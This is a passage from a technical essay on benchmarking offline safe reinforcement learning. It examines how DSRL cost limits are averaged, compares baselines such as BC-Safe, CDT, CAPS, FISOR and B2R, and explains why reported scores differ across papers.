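These scores are out of date as a ranking. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a normalised cost within the limit on 36 of the 38 tasks. But the averaging problem also affects newer methods. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang et al., 2024) states that its method, LSPC, doesn't depend on the limit and is tested at DSRL's three limits only for consistency. The reward-maximising version of LSPC counts as safe on all 28 tasks in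 the paper's table, but its average is above 0.58 on two of them, CarPush2 (0.62) and DroneCircle (0.60). If LSPC's cost really is the same at every limit, its cost return is about 21.3 on CarPush2, where the tightest limit is 20, and about 10.3 on DroneCircle, where the tightest limit is 10. These violations are small, but a user with a tight limit would want to know about them.

Averaging the reward hides a related problem. When the limit is 20, the car with a constant cost of 34 drives through hazards for 14 steps too many, but any reward it earns in those steps still counts toward its average. A policy that slows down to respect the limit has a lower average reward, and the table doesn't show why.

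### Stricter limits

Zheng and colleagues use only one limit per task, 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two suites. They chose these limits, which are half of DSRL's lowest, to resemble safety-critical applications such as industrial control and autonomous driving. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2025, uses a limit of 5 for its main results on the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks and gives industrial processes and energy systems as examples of such applications. Its method, O3SRL, repeatedly adjusts the penalty on cost while an ordinary offline RL algorithm trains the policy.

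The stricter limit changes which methods pass on those eight tasks. In DSRL's 2024 results, which use three limits, BC-Safe is safe on six of the tasks and CDT on five. In the O3SRL experiments, which use a limit of 5, BC-Safe is safe on one and CDT on two. Different researchers ran the two sets of experiments, so the limit may not explain the whole drop. Zheng and colleagues also found CDT safe on two of the eight tasks at a limit of 5, but only one of these, DroneRun, is a task where CDT was also safe in the O3SRL experiments.

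BC-Safe's results drop because a lower limit leaves it fewer trajectories to copy. Many of those may also lie just under the limit, where a small copying error is enough to exceed it. CPQ improved from four safe tasks to five, so a tight limit doesn't hurt every method.

Changing the cost limit can reverse the ranking of CDT and FISOR on Bullet-Safety-Gym's CarCircle task. With DSRL's three limits, CDT has a reward of 0.75 and an average cost of 0.95, so it is safe and ranks well ahead of FISOR, whose reward is 0.40 in the table of Koirala and colleagues. At a limit of 5, Zheng and colleagues report a normalised cost of 2.19 for CDT, so it fails, while FISOR passes with the same reward of 0.40. FISOR tries to avoid violations altogether, so it doesn't use the extra cost that a looser limit allows.

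Low limits favour methods that minimise violations, and high limits favour methods that can earn more reward when allowed more cost. Which is fairer depends on the deployment. If cost stands for wear on a machine or brief speeding, an operator may accept more of it in one place than in another, so a range of limits is realistic. If every unit of cost is a near miss in a chemical plant, results at a limit of 80 are irrelevant.

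### Zero cost

If any violation counts as an accident, the natural cost limit is zero. Wang and Zhang train their November 2026 method, Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL), for zero cost, but they score it and the methods they compare it with at a limit of 10 on all 17 tasks. One of MoViL's components also clones trajectories with cost returns of up to 10. MoViL passes all 17 tasks, which is evidence that it meets a strict average limit but not that it achieves its objective of zero cost.

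Their table allows a rough test of the zero-cost objective. MoViL's normalised cost is 0.00 on five of the 17 tasks, and FISOR's is 0.00 on six. A literal zero-cost test would therefore put FISOR slightly ahead, even though MoViL's average costs are much lower (0.04 against 0.17 on Bullet-Safety-Gym and 0.03 against 0.38 on MetaDrive). Counting only zero-cost tasks, like setting a loose limit, fails to distinguish a cost return of 0.4 from one of 7.

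A policy that scores 0.00 may still have incurred some cost. At a limit of 10, that score means an average cost return below 0.05, so there could have been one or two violations in the 60 test episodes. Even if there were none, the policy could still cause a violation in about one episode in 20 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, if the episodes are independent). Supporting a claim of zero violations takes many more episodes than the usual 60.

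A benchmark designer also has to check that zero cost is possible, because an episode that starts in a state with no safe action will exceed a limit of zero whatever the method does. On CarGoal1, FISOR has a normalised cost of 0.83 at a limit of 10, or about 8 hazard steps per episode. That result alone doesn't show how many of those steps a better policy could have avoided.

Normalised cost is a poor measure at κ = 0 because it depends on the size of DSRL's added constant. The raw cost return and the share of zero-cost episodes are easier to interpret.

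### Retraining or conditioning on the limit

Most methods build the limit into training, so a new limit requires a new policy. A limit-conditioned policy instead takes the limit as an input. CDT receives the remaining allowance at every step, and CAPS switches between policies trained beforehand. RCDT, from February 2026, extends CDT with a cost penalty and gives more weight to trajectories with high reward and low cost. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one RCDT policy per dataset and seed and tests it at all three DSRL limits.

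Covering DSRL's 38 tasks with three seeds and three limits takes 342 training runs for a method that is retrained for each limit and 114 for a limit-conditioned one. With ten limits, the retrained method needs 1,140 runs and the conditioned one still needs 114. But a single run of a conditioned method can take much more computation. Liu and colleagues, for example, trained CDT on A100 GPUs and every other baseline on CPUs with four threads. A fair comparison should report the hardware and the total computing time needed to cover all the tested limits.

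For a method that is retrained for each limit, the experiment measures whether the algorithm can produce a good policy when the limit is known in advance. A limit-conditioned policy must instead respond correctly to a limit it receives only once it is in use. It may perform worse than a specialised policy at every limit and still be the better choice for an operator whose limit changes daily.

The O3SRL experiments include both methods trained for a single limit and limit-conditioned methods. At a limit of 5, O3SRL, which was trained for exactly that limit, was safe on all eight tasks. Among the limit-conditioned methods, CAPS was safe on six, CCAC (whose policy and value estimates both take the limit as an input) on four and CDT on two. O3SRL's advantage comes partly from training for the tested limit, but that is clearly not enough by itself, since BC-Safe, BEAR-Lag and COptiDICE were also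 trained with the limit of 5 and each was safe on only one task.

Chen and colleagues consider limits that vary between users or change within an episode. They write the problem with a separate limit for each stretch of the episode. DSRL's protocol has no such test, but one would be easy to add. For example, the car could start CarGoal1 with a cost allowance of 40, and at step 500 the tester could cut whatever remains to 5. The cost in the second half would then show whether the policy reacts. An ordinary retrained policy can't react, because it doesn't receive the limit as an input. To include one, the tester would have to swap in another policy halfway.

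Limit-conditioned methods still require some choices in advance. Bai and colleagues note that CDT and RCDT both use a fixed reference limit for each dataset during training. In RCDT, the penalty on cost grows when the estimated cost is above this reference and shrinks when it is below. Results may therefore be better at the reference limit than far from it, so a paper should state the reference and also test other limits. CDT and RCDT also need a target reward for each cost limit. Koirala and colleagues call this choice non-trivial because it is hard to satisfy both targets at once. Two researchers can run the same CDT policy at the same limit and get different costs because they set different target rewards.

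### Labelling the methods

An average over limits can't show whether a policy adjusts its cost to the limit it is given. Bai and colleagues write that their protocol directly validates RCDT's ability to adapt without retraining, but their main table contains only averages. On nine of its 34 tasks, RCDT's average normalised cost is between 0.9 and 1. A policy that closely follows all three limits would score in that range, but so would one that ignores the limit and always has a cost return of 33.

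Baselines are also easy to mislabel. BC-Safe's training data depend on the cost limit, so it has to be retrained when the limit changes, as Koirala and colleagues note. Bai and colleagues list it among the methods that need only one policy for all limits, although the BC-Safe scores in their table are the ones Liu and colleagues published in 2024 for retrained policies. They also list FISOR among the methods they retrain for each limit, but FISOR doesn't need retraining because its objective has no cost limit.

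A results table should therefore have a column showing whether each method is retrained for every limit, takes the limit as an input or doesn't use it. For methods that don't use the limit, one set of test episodes is enough, and the researcher can divide the same cost return by each limit. Some of these methods have other settings that affect how cautious they are. LSPC can restrict its choice of actions more or less tightly, and FISOR is less cautious when it chooses among fewer candidate actions. If a researcher adjusts such a setting for each limit, the method belongs with the retrained or adjusted ones, and the researcher should report the adjustment in the paper.

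Researchers can compare retrained and limit-conditioned methods directly by testing both at cost limits that neither used in training or tuning. Suppose a retrained method has policies for limits of 20, 40 and 80, and the new limit is 50. The sensible fallback is to use the policy for 40. A limit-conditioned policy given the limit 50 should earn at least as much reward as this fallback while staying within the limit. If it doesn't, its only advantage is that it needs fewer training runs.

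### Requested and achieved cost

The simplest improvement is to report the results for each limit separately. This needs no extra experiments, since computing the average already requires the separate scores. If a paper has room for only one cost per task, the largest normalised cost over the limits is a better choice than the mean. For the car with a constant cost of 34, the largest normalised cost is 1.70, which is clearly unsafe.

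A plot of achieved cost against requested limit shows more. Each method is a line, and points above the diagonal are violations. A method that ignores the limit produces a flat line. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives separate results at limits of 5, 20 and 40 for four tasks, and multiplying each normalised cost by its limit recovers the cost return. The rewards are in brackets:

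| Task | Limit 5 | Limit 20 | Limit 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 0.0 (0.25) | 1.2 (0.26) | 28.4 (0.53) |
| DroneRun | 3.4 (0.32) | 8.2 (0.38) | 17.6 (0.38) |
| BallCircle | 0.3 (0.62) | 11.6 (0.69) | 25.6 (0.76) |
| DroneCircle | 1.2 (0.49) | 7.2 (0.53) | 34.0 (0.65) |

O3SRL stays within every limit, and its cost rises with the limit on all four tasks. On BallRun, it incurs almost no cost at a limit of 20, and its reward doubles when the limit is raised to 40. Its average normalised cost, 0.26, would suggest that it is equally cautious at every limit. On DroneRun, raising the limit from 20 to 40 doubles the cost and adds no reward, so an operator has no reason to allow it. The plot of cost therefore needs a plot of reward beside it, because a policy far below the diagonal may be too cautious or may already earn all the reward that the task offers.

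Zheng and colleagues varied the cost limit in three environments and found that most methods with an average-cost constraint were highly sensitive to it. In some cases, a lower limit led to a higher final cost. An operator who tightened the limit after a violation would then increase the cost further, and averaging the results over several limits would hide this.

### Limits that few trajectories meet

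The same limit can be easy on one task and hard on another. Every recorded CarRun trajectory meets DSRL's loosest limit for that task. In Safety-Gymnasium's CarCircle2, however, the highest recorded cost return is 400, five times the loosest limit of 80. A fixed limit is also stricter in longer episodes. If each unsafe step adds a cost of 1, a limit of 10 allows violations in 10% of a 100-step BallRun episode but only 2% of a full 500-step AntCircle episode.

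Bai and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect trouble where the data are thin. They consider an idealised CDT with unlimited data, in a nearly deterministic task, and bound the gap between the requested and achieved returns by a constant times

ε (1/α + 2) H²

Here H is the episode length and ε is the largest probability that a step differs from its usual outcome. α measures coverage, meaning that from every starting state the behaviour policy must produce the requested combination of reward and cost with probability at least α. If α falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the bracket grows from 12 to 102, so the bound becomes 8.5 times looser. The result doesn't predict the size of the error. Bai and colleagues describe the inequality for cost as a bound on the mismatch, but as printed it covers only the case where the policy incurs less cost than requested, and safety depends on the case where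 it incurs more. Still, the result suggests that asking for high reward at very low cost is least reliable when few recorded trajectories achieve both.

A benchmark that uses only well-covered limits would miss this weakness. One solution is to set each task's limits by the share of recorded trajectories that meet them, for example at the values that 2%, 20% and 60% meet. Keeping DSRL's usual limits as well would allow comparison with older papers. Liu and colleagues suggest using DSRL's partial discarding filter to remove trajectories within a band of costs, so that researchers can test methods at cost limits missing from the training data. If the filter deletes every CarGoal1 trajectory with a cost return between 15 and 30, a limit of 20 falls inside the gap.

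An offline method can fail at a given cost limit even if the method is sound, because the data may not contain enough information to find a safe policy, or the task may not allow one. To rule out the second explanation, the benchmark designer can train an agent online in the simulator at the same limit. If that agent stays within the limit and earns a reasonable reward, the task allows a safe policy, and readers can compare the offline methods' rewards with the agent's.

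## Choosing the baselines

CAPS has a normalised reward of 0.33 on CarGoal1. Whether that is good depends on how simpler methods score with the same data and under the same limits. OSRL contains seven such baselines, and later papers have added about as many again. The choice of baselines can make a new method look strong or ordinary, so readers need to know how each one works and what outperforming it shows.

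### Behaviour cloning

BC-All and BC-Safe both choose the policy π that minimises

−Σ log π(a | s)

The sum runs over recorded steps, so minimising it makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. BC-All uses every trajectory, and BC-Safe uses only those with C(τ) ≤ κ. Neither uses the rewards, and BC-Safe uses the costs only to select trajectories.

BC-All imitates every recorded drive, so its score is roughly what the average recorded driver achieves. A method that does no better is no improvement on plain imitation. BC-Safe shows how well a user can do by discarding the unsafe drives and copying the rest. It never estimates future cost, so it avoids the errors that Liu and colleagues consider the main difficulty for methods based on value estimates.

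### An adjustable fine

BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag each take an existing offline RL algorithm and add a fine for cost. They train two critics, which are networks that estimate the future reward and the future cost of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the two estimates as

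Q_r(s, a) = r + γ E[Q_r(s′, a′)]

Q_c(s, a) = c + γ E[Q_c(s′, a′)]

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's action there and γ is the discount factor. The policy then maximises the average of

Q_r(s, a) − λ (Q_c(s, a) − κ)

The weight λ on the cost penalty rises while the estimated cost is above the limit. BCQ and BEAR differ in how they keep the policy close to the data. BCQ trains a model to propose actions like the recorded ones and lets the policy make only small changes to them. BEAR lets the policy pick its own actions but penalises their distance from the recorded ones.

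Liu and colleagues set the penalty with the same kind of PID rule that they used when collecting the data. With their settings, an estimated cost 10 above the limit adds 1 to the penalty immediately and about 0.03 more with each update while the excess lasts. During data collection, they measured the excess in real episodes, but an offline learner has to estimate it with the cost critic. If the limit is 20 and the critic estimates a true cost of 30 as 15, the policy receives no penalty.

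Xu and colleagues also argue that staying close to the data can conflict with staying within the limit. If many of the recorded cars cut through hazards, a policy that resembles the data has to cut through some too. They call this combination of safe RL and offline RL the naive approach.

The O3SRL method in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* is a newer and much stronger version of the fine. It replaces the reward in the dataset with

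r′ = r − λ (c − (1 − γ) κ)

and trains an ordinary offline RL algorithm on the result. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 20, the car has an allowance of 0.2 per step. If λ = 2, a step inside a hazard costs it 1.6 and a step outside one earns it 0.4.

O3SRL chooses λ, the penalty on cost, from five values between 0 and 5 using a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which options to favour. After every ten training steps, the bandit shifts towards penalties under which the current policy scores badly. These are high if the policy incurs too much cost and low if it stays well below the cost limit. O3SRL trains the policy with TD3+BC, which adds a behaviour-cloning term to ordinary reward maximisation. It therefore shows how well a standard offline learner can perform with a well-chosen penalty.

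### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

CPQ, the method that Xu and colleagues propose instead of the naive approach, has no explicit rule for staying close to the data. It trains the cost critic to give unfamiliar actions a high cost by minimising

(Q_c(s, a) − target)² − α Q_c(s, ã)

The target is the usual estimate, c + γ E[Q_c(s′, a′)], and ã is an unfamiliar action. To detect such actions, CPQ trains a network to compress recorded actions into short codes and flags any action with an improbable code. The weight α grows until the flagged actions have an estimated cost of about 1.5 times the limit. CPQ then changes the reward critic to

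Q_r(s, a) = r + γ E[1(Q_c(s′, a′) ≤ κ) Q_r(s′, a′)]

where 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose no recorded car passes a cluster of hazards on the right. Under a limit of 20, CPQ pushes the estimated cost of going right towards 30. The condition then fails, and the reward critic counts nothing the car would earn afterwards. The same factor appears in the policy's objective.

Xu and colleagues intend the 0 as a pessimistic estimate, and they assume that rewards are never negative. In CarGoal1, however, the car loses reward when it moves away from the goal. If an unsafe action has a negative true value, replacing that value with 0 makes the action more attractive. If nearly every action fails the condition, nearly all of them get the same value of 0, and the policy has no incentive to move.

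In DSRL's 2024 results, CPQ's normalised cost is 12.51 on CarButton2, where a car has to press buttons, but almost zero on every MetaDrive task. The results don't show what causes this difference.

### Reweighting the data

COptiDICE estimates how often a good policy would visit each recorded situation, relative to how often the data contain it. If a certain state and action make up 2% of the data and their weight is 3, the new policy should spend 6% of its time there. Leaving out a penalty for straying from the data, the weights w solve

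maximise E[w(s, a) r(s, a)] subject to E[w(s, a) c(s, a)] ≤ limit

with both averages taken over the data. The weights must also be consistent, so that the policy enters each state as often as it leaves it. Bai and colleagues note that this is a convex problem, which in principle avoids the unstable interplay between policy, critics and fine.

COptiDICE exceeded the limit on all nine MetaDrive tasks in the 2024 results. Zheng and colleagues suggest that methods of this type perform worse because they fit their estimates by minimising the error between successive predictions.

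### Asking for a reward and a cost

CDT is also a form of cloning, but its policy receives a request along with the state. Bai and colleagues write its training loss as

−Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, R̄ₜ, C̄ₜ, recent history)

R̄ₜ is the reward the recorded driver collected from step t onward, and C̄ₜ is the cost it incurred over the same steps. At test time, the user supplies a target reward and the cost limit instead. A car that starts with a cost limit of 20 and spends three steps in a hazard has 17 left, and CDT uses that remaining amount to pick its next action.

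With unlimited data, Bai and colleagues show, the trained policy would be

π(a | s) = π_β(a | s) × P(F | s, a) / P(F | s)

where π_β is the behaviour policy and F is the requested combination of reward and cost. Suppose 80% of the recorded cars pass a cluster on the left and 20% on the right. If 5% of the left-hand drives and 30% of the right-hand drives end with the requested result, CDT goes left with probability 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.1 = 40% and right with probability 60%.

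The formula doesn't separate skill from luck. Even if the right-hand drives did well because of chance events that the car could not observe in advance, CDT learns to prefer the right. Liu and colleagues find that CDT performs poorly on the most random tasks.

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, identify another weakness. CDT treats the cost limit as a target to hit, although a user only wants the cost to stay below it. At a limit of 20, CDT learns mainly from drives that cost about 20, and the data may contain few of them. Their method, B2R, first discards all trajectories over the limit, as BC-Safe does. It then relabels the others as if they had started with the full allowance:

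C̄′ₜ = C̄ₜ + (κ − C(τ))

For a drive with a total cost of 5 and a limit of 20, the formula adds 15 to every label, so the labels run from 20 down to 15 instead of from 5 to 0. The recorded actions stay the same. When the user enters a limit of 20, B2R can draw on every safe drive. The filter and the labels both depend on κ, so the training data change with the limit.

Besides its cost penalty and trajectory weights, RCDT adds a reward critic to CDT, which steers the policy towards better actions.

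### Later methods with separate reward and cost estimates

CAPS, FISOR and LSPC first train critics to estimate reward and cost, then extract a policy from them. All three train the critics with implicit Q-learning (IQL) or a variant of it, which estimates the value of good actions using only actions that the recorded drivers took.

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduce CAPS. In its simplest form it trains one policy for high reward and one for low cost, and at each step it switches between their suggestions. It first keeps the suggested actions that satisfy

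cost so far + Q_c(s, a) ≤ κ

and then picks the one with the highest estimated reward. Suppose the limit is 20 and the car has already incurred a cost of 12. If the fast policy's action has an estimated future cost of 10 and the careful policy's has 5, the totals are 22 and 17, so CAPS takes the careful action. If both totals exceed the limit, it takes the action with the lowest estimated cost.

The estimate Q_c assumes the car will drive as safely as possible after this one action, so the filter checks whether the car could still recover. Chemingui and colleagues also tried estimating the future cost of each policy separately. Those estimates often exceeded the limit, and the car became too cautious.

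If the cost critic is perfect and the cost limit κ is achievable, CAPS's expected cost is provably at most κ + Tε, where T is the episode length and ε is the largest amount by which chance can change the lowest achievable future cost in one step. With a limit of 20, 1,000-step episodes and an ε of 0.01, the bound allows an expected cost of 30. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly in tasks with almost no randomness.

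FISOR aims at zero violations and relies on its estimate of the worst future violation, assuming that the car drives as safely as possible. A state is feasible if this estimate is at most zero. FISOR then clones the recorded actions with weights:

- In feasible states, actions that lead out of the feasible region get a weight of zero, and the others get more weight the more reward they promise.
- In infeasible states, the weight depends only on how much an action reduces the coming violation.

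The second rule teaches the car to get out of unsafe situations. Without it, FISOR's normalised cost on CarGoal1 rose from 0.83 to 4.00 with a cost limit of 10. The policy is a diffusion model, which generates an action by gradually removing noise. At each step, FISOR generates 16 candidate actions and takes the one it predicts to be safest.

LSPC, the method of Koirala and colleagues, trains a network to turn a short code into an action. Training gives more weight to recorded actions with a low estimated cost, so codes near zero produce typical safe actions. The cautious version, LSPC-S, picks codes at random from a small range around zero. LSPC-O trains a second network to find the code in that range with the highest expected reward.

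### Why a new method has to beat BC-Safe

The versions of CAPS, FISOR and LSPC that use these weights multiply the cloning loss at each step by a number that depends on estimated reward or cost. BC-Safe uses a much cruder weight, which is 1 for every step of a trajectory within the limit and 0 for every other step. Comparing these methods with BC-Safe therefore tests whether the additional estimates improve the results.

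BC-Safe does surprisingly well. Counting the tasks with an average normalised cost of at most 1 in the results that Liu and colleagues published in 2024 gives the following totals:

| Method | Safe tasks out of 38 | Safe tasks with a reward above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 31 | 28 |
| CDT | 21 | 21 |
| CPQ | 20 | 6 |
| BEAR-Lag | 14 | 6 |
| BCQ-Lag | 8 | 8 |
| COptiDICE | 8 | 8 |
| BC-All | 7 | 7 |

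The 0.05 cut-off is arbitrary and only removes policies that earn almost nothing. BC-Safe is weak on reward. CDT earns more on 15 of the 18 tasks where both are safe.

These results are out of date as a ranking of the field. CAPS with IQL stays within the averaged limit on 34 of the 38 tasks, and Su and colleagues report 35 for B2R. But a paper that compares its method only with the lower rows of this table makes progress look larger than it is. Chemingui and colleagues, like Zheng and colleagues, include BC-All but not BC-Safe in their main tables.

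Chemingui and colleagues describe CDT as the second-best method, with 19 safe tasks. CPQ is safe on 20 in their own table, although it has a negative reward on eleven of those. BC-Safe's 31 would have put it well ahead of both. The average rewards, with costs in brackets, are also close in two of the three suites:

| Suite | BC-Safe | CAPS (IQL) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, 21 tasks | 0.34 (0.75) | 0.36 (0.72) |
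| Bullet-Safety-Gym, 8 tasks | 0.52 (0.82) | 0.57 (0.79) |
| MetaDrive, 9 tasks | 0.18 (0.58) | 0.36 (0.51) |

On the 30 tasks where both CAPS and BC-Safe are safe, CAPS has the higher reward on 22, BC-Safe on seven, and they tie on one. CAPS's advantage is fairly consistent, but it never exceeds 0.09 in Safety-Gymnasium. The two sets of scores also come from separate runs by different researchers, and BC-All's average MetaDrive cost was 2.06 in one set and 1.11 in the other. CAPS probably beats BC-Safe on most tasks, but showing this would require running both methods under the same conditions.

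Koirala and colleagues include BC-Safe, using the scores from the 2024 DSRL paper. In their table of 28 tasks, FISOR is safe on all 28 and BC-Safe on 24. But BC-Safe has a higher average reward than FISOR in Safety-Gymnasium (0.38 against 0.30) and Bullet-Safety-Gym (0.52 against 0.39). FISOR's average reward is higher only in MetaDrive (0.36 against 0.18).

LSPC-O is also safe on all 28 tasks. Its average reward in the MetaDrive driving simulator is 0.72, four times BC-Safe's. In the other two suites, its average reward is only 0.02 higher, although its average costs are much lower. A single average over all 28 tasks would not show that almost all of the gain in reward comes from MetaDrive.

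B2R is the most informative method to compare with BC-Safe, because both train on exactly the same trajectories. In Safety-Gymnasium, B2R's average reward is 0.42 against BC-Safe's 0.34, at nearly the same cost. On CarGoal1, the rewards are 0.52 and 0.24. Data selection can't explain this difference, so it must come from B2R's relabelled costs, requested reward or transformer network.

When Zheng and colleagues replaced FISOR's diffusion model with a simpler policy network, its normalised cost on CarGoal1 rose from 0.83 to 2.71. If a new method uses a diffusion model or a transformer, the researcher should therefore also train BC-Safe with the same network. Otherwise, an improvement that comes from better imitation of the data may be credited to the way the method handles safety.

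Among the other recent papers, Bai and colleagues include BC-Safe with its 2024 scores, and the O3SRL paper runs it again at a limit of 5 and reports much worse results.

BC-Safe has more room for improvement on some tasks than on others. It fails on CarCircle1 and CarCircle2, with normalised costs of 1.38 and 3.38. CDT, CAPS and B2R also fail on both tasks, and Koirala and colleagues leave them out of their table. A method that passed both tasks with a reasonable reward would show an improvement over BC-Safe that the usual comparisons don't.

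### A do-nothing reference

A method can also pass the safety test without attempting the task. In the 2024 results, CPQ averages a reward of −0.06 and a cost of 0.06 on the nine MetaDrive tasks. It counts as safe on all nine, but a negative normalised reward means its reward was below that of the worst reference drive, so the car presumably went almost nowhere. Koirala and colleagues call CPQ trivially safe on one of these tasks.

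BEAR-Lag's average MetaDrive reward is 0.02, so its nine safe results there are hardly better. On AntVelocity, CPQ and BEAR-Lag both have a reward of −1.01 and a cost of 0.00, with a standard deviation of zero. Because their scores are identical, the two algorithms probably failed in the same way, for example with a robot that falls over immediately.

The researcher can identify such cases by running a policy that does nothing, which needs test episodes but no training. For the car, this policy sends a zero command at every step. A robot that needs power to stay upright may fall over under a zero command, so the researcher may have to write a simple controller that holds it still.

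This run is needed because standing still can score above or below a normalised reward of 0. In CarGoal1, a motionless car earns nothing, because the reward depends on how much closer it gets to the goal. With the invented reference returns of 5 and 40, its normalised reward would be (0 − 5) / (40 − 5) = −0.14, so a method with a normalised reward of 0 would be better than standing still. If the lowest reference return were negative, the motionless car would score above 0, and the same method would be worse than standing still.

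A motionless car would also be a useful reference for stronger methods. On CarButton2, BC-Safe and B2R have a reward of −0.01, CAPS has −0.08 and LSPC-O has −0.12. All four are safe, but their returns are below the lowest reference return. Nobody can say whether any of them has learned to press a button until someone runs a motionless car on this task.

A baseline that ignores cost shows whether the limit restricts anything. Chemingui and colleagues trained an IQL policy for reward alone on CarGoal1, and it had a cost return of about 25 and a reward of about 0.34. That cost exceeds a limit of 20 but is well below limits of 40 and 80. Meeting either of the two higher limits is therefore no evidence that a method based on IQL handles safety well.

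### What BC-Safe can't test

BC-Safe needs enough safe trajectories to copy, so tight cost limits are hard for it to meet. On five of the seven tasks it failed in the O3SRL experiments, its normalised cost was between 1.15 and 1.62, so its cost return was at most about 8 under a limit of 5. Copying only trajectories with a cost of at most 2 or 3 might have brought some of these results within the limit, but would have left even fewer trajectories to learn from.

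BC-Safe, which is plain behavior cloning on safe data only, failed on every task in the PROCO experiments, so beating it under tight limits may be easy. Tight limits are also difficult for stronger methods. CAPS was safe on 33 tasks at limits of 20 and 40, but on only 18 at limits of 5 and 10.

BC-Safe also can't combine parts of different drives. Suppose the limit is 20 and the log contains two drives that pass through nearly the same state halfway:

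| Drive | First half: reward, cost | Second half: reward, cost | Total: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15, 0 | 12, 30 | 27, 30 |
| B | 4, 10 | 10, 5 | 14, 15 |
| First half of A, second half of B | 15, 0 | 10, 5 | 25, 5 |

BC-Safe imitates only the safe trajectories in a dataset. Xu and colleagues argue against this because the discarded trajectories may contain the stretches with the highest reward. Suppose a dataset contains two drives, and drive A is unsafe only because of its second half. BC-Safe discards drive A and copies drive B, for a reward of 14. A method that stitches the good halves together gets 25 at a third of drive B's cost. A researcher can use DSRL's tempting datasets to show that a new method can stitch. On the standard datasets, a small lead over BC-Safe could have simpler causes than stitching.

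One such cause is that BC-Safe ignores reward, so it imitates slow safe drivers as closely as fast ones. An easy remedy is to clone only the quarter of safe trajectories with the highest reward. None of the results tables discussed in this section includes this variant, but it would separate the benefit of choosing better examples from the benefit of stitching. When layouts are random, the highest rewards may come from the luckiest starts, so the researcher should report this variant next to ordinary BC-Safe.

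The closest method with published results is TraC, which learns to imitate trajectories with good rewards and costs and to avoid the others. In Su and colleagues' table, TraC's average reward in Safety-Gymnasium is 0.40, compared with 0.34 for BC-Safe and 0.42 for B2R. Selecting trajectories by reward may therefore account for much of B2R's lead over BC-Safe, though TraC's average cost is also higher, at 0.92.

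### A minimum set

A comparison needs baselines that answer different questions. The following set is small enough for most papers:

| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| Do-nothing policy | Can a policy meet the limit without attempting the task? |
| The new method with cost ignored | Does the limit restrict anything on this task? |
| BC-All | How good and how safe is the recorded behaviour? |
| BC-Safe, with the new method's policy network | Does the method achieve more than copying safe trajectories? |
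| O3SRL | Does it achieve more than a standard offline learner with an adjustable fine? |
| A strong recent method with the same aim | Does it improve on what is already available? |

The choice for the last row depends on what the paper claims. CAPS is the natural comparison for a policy that adapts to new limits, and FISOR is the natural one for a policy that aims for zero violations. A new sequence model should be compared with B2R, and also with CDT if it builds on CDT's code. LSPC-O is a good general choice because it was safe on all 28 tasks in its own paper and didn't need retraining for new limits.

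The baseline set excludes BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag, CPQ and COptiDICE. They are useful for comparison with older papers and for studying why value estimates fail under a cost limit. But BC-Safe was safe on more tasks than any of them in 2024, so beating all four doesn't show that a new method is better than imitating the safe trajectories in the dataset.

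## Checking implementations and reused numbers

After choosing the baselines, a researcher can either rerun their code or copy their scores from an earlier paper. Rerunning the code can produce scores that differ from the published ones for reasons that are hard to trace. Copied scores may come from tests that used different cost limits.

### One baseline in two papers

Liu and colleagues published scores for CDT, the constrained decision transformer, with the DSRL benchmark in 2024. Chemingui and colleagues ran CDT again for their comparison with CAPS. Both groups used the same 38 tasks, the same three cost limits, three seeds and 20 test episodes per policy, so their scores should agree apart from chance. In Safety-Gymnasium, the rewards do, but many of the costs don't:

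| Task | Reward, Liu and colleagues | Reward, Chemingui and colleagues | Cost, Liu and colleagues | Cost, Chemingui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton2 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 1.58 | 3.53 |
| PointButton1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.68 | 2.99 |
| CarCircle2 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 2.53 | 4.22 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 1.21 | 1.18 |
| Average of 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.06 | 1.66 |

How CDT compares with newer methods depends on which source its scores come from. CAPS (with IQL) has an average reward of 0.36 and a cost of 0.72 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In the first set of scores, CDT's reward is 50% higher than that of CAPS, and its cost is 6% over the limit. In the second, CDT has the same reward as CAPS, but its cost is 66% over the limit.

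Five tasks also change sides. PointPush2, DroneCircle and two MetaDrive tasks go from safe to unsafe in the rerun, and a third MetaDrive task, mediumdense, goes from unsafe to safe. MetaDrive is also where the rewards disagree most. On mediumdense, CDT's reward is 0.88 in the DSRL paper and 0.21 in the rerun. This lowers CDT's total from 21 safe tasks to 18. (The text of the CAPS paper gives 19, but only 18 of the costs in its table are at or below 1.)

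Both sets of scores are outdated as a guide to the best methods, since B2R later stayed within the averaged limits on 35 of the 38 tasks. But papers from late 2026 still include CDT as a baseline, so its true safety cost still matters.

### Narrowing down the cause

The main text of the CAPS paper doesn't discuss the difference, but the two tables contain some clues. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, CDT's average costs are close, at 1.04 and 1.09. In the velocity tasks they are 0.41 and 0.48. Almost all of the gap comes from the 16 navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, where the other baselines that both groups tested changed much less:

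| Method | Average navigation cost, Liu and colleagues | Average navigation cost, Chemingui and colleagues | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | 2.66 | 2.70 | +1% |
| BEAR-Lag | 2.42 | 2.46 | +2% |
| CPQ | 3.31 | 3.49 | +6% |
| BC-All | 1.98 | 2.42 | +22% |
| CDT | 1.26 | 2.03 | +61% |

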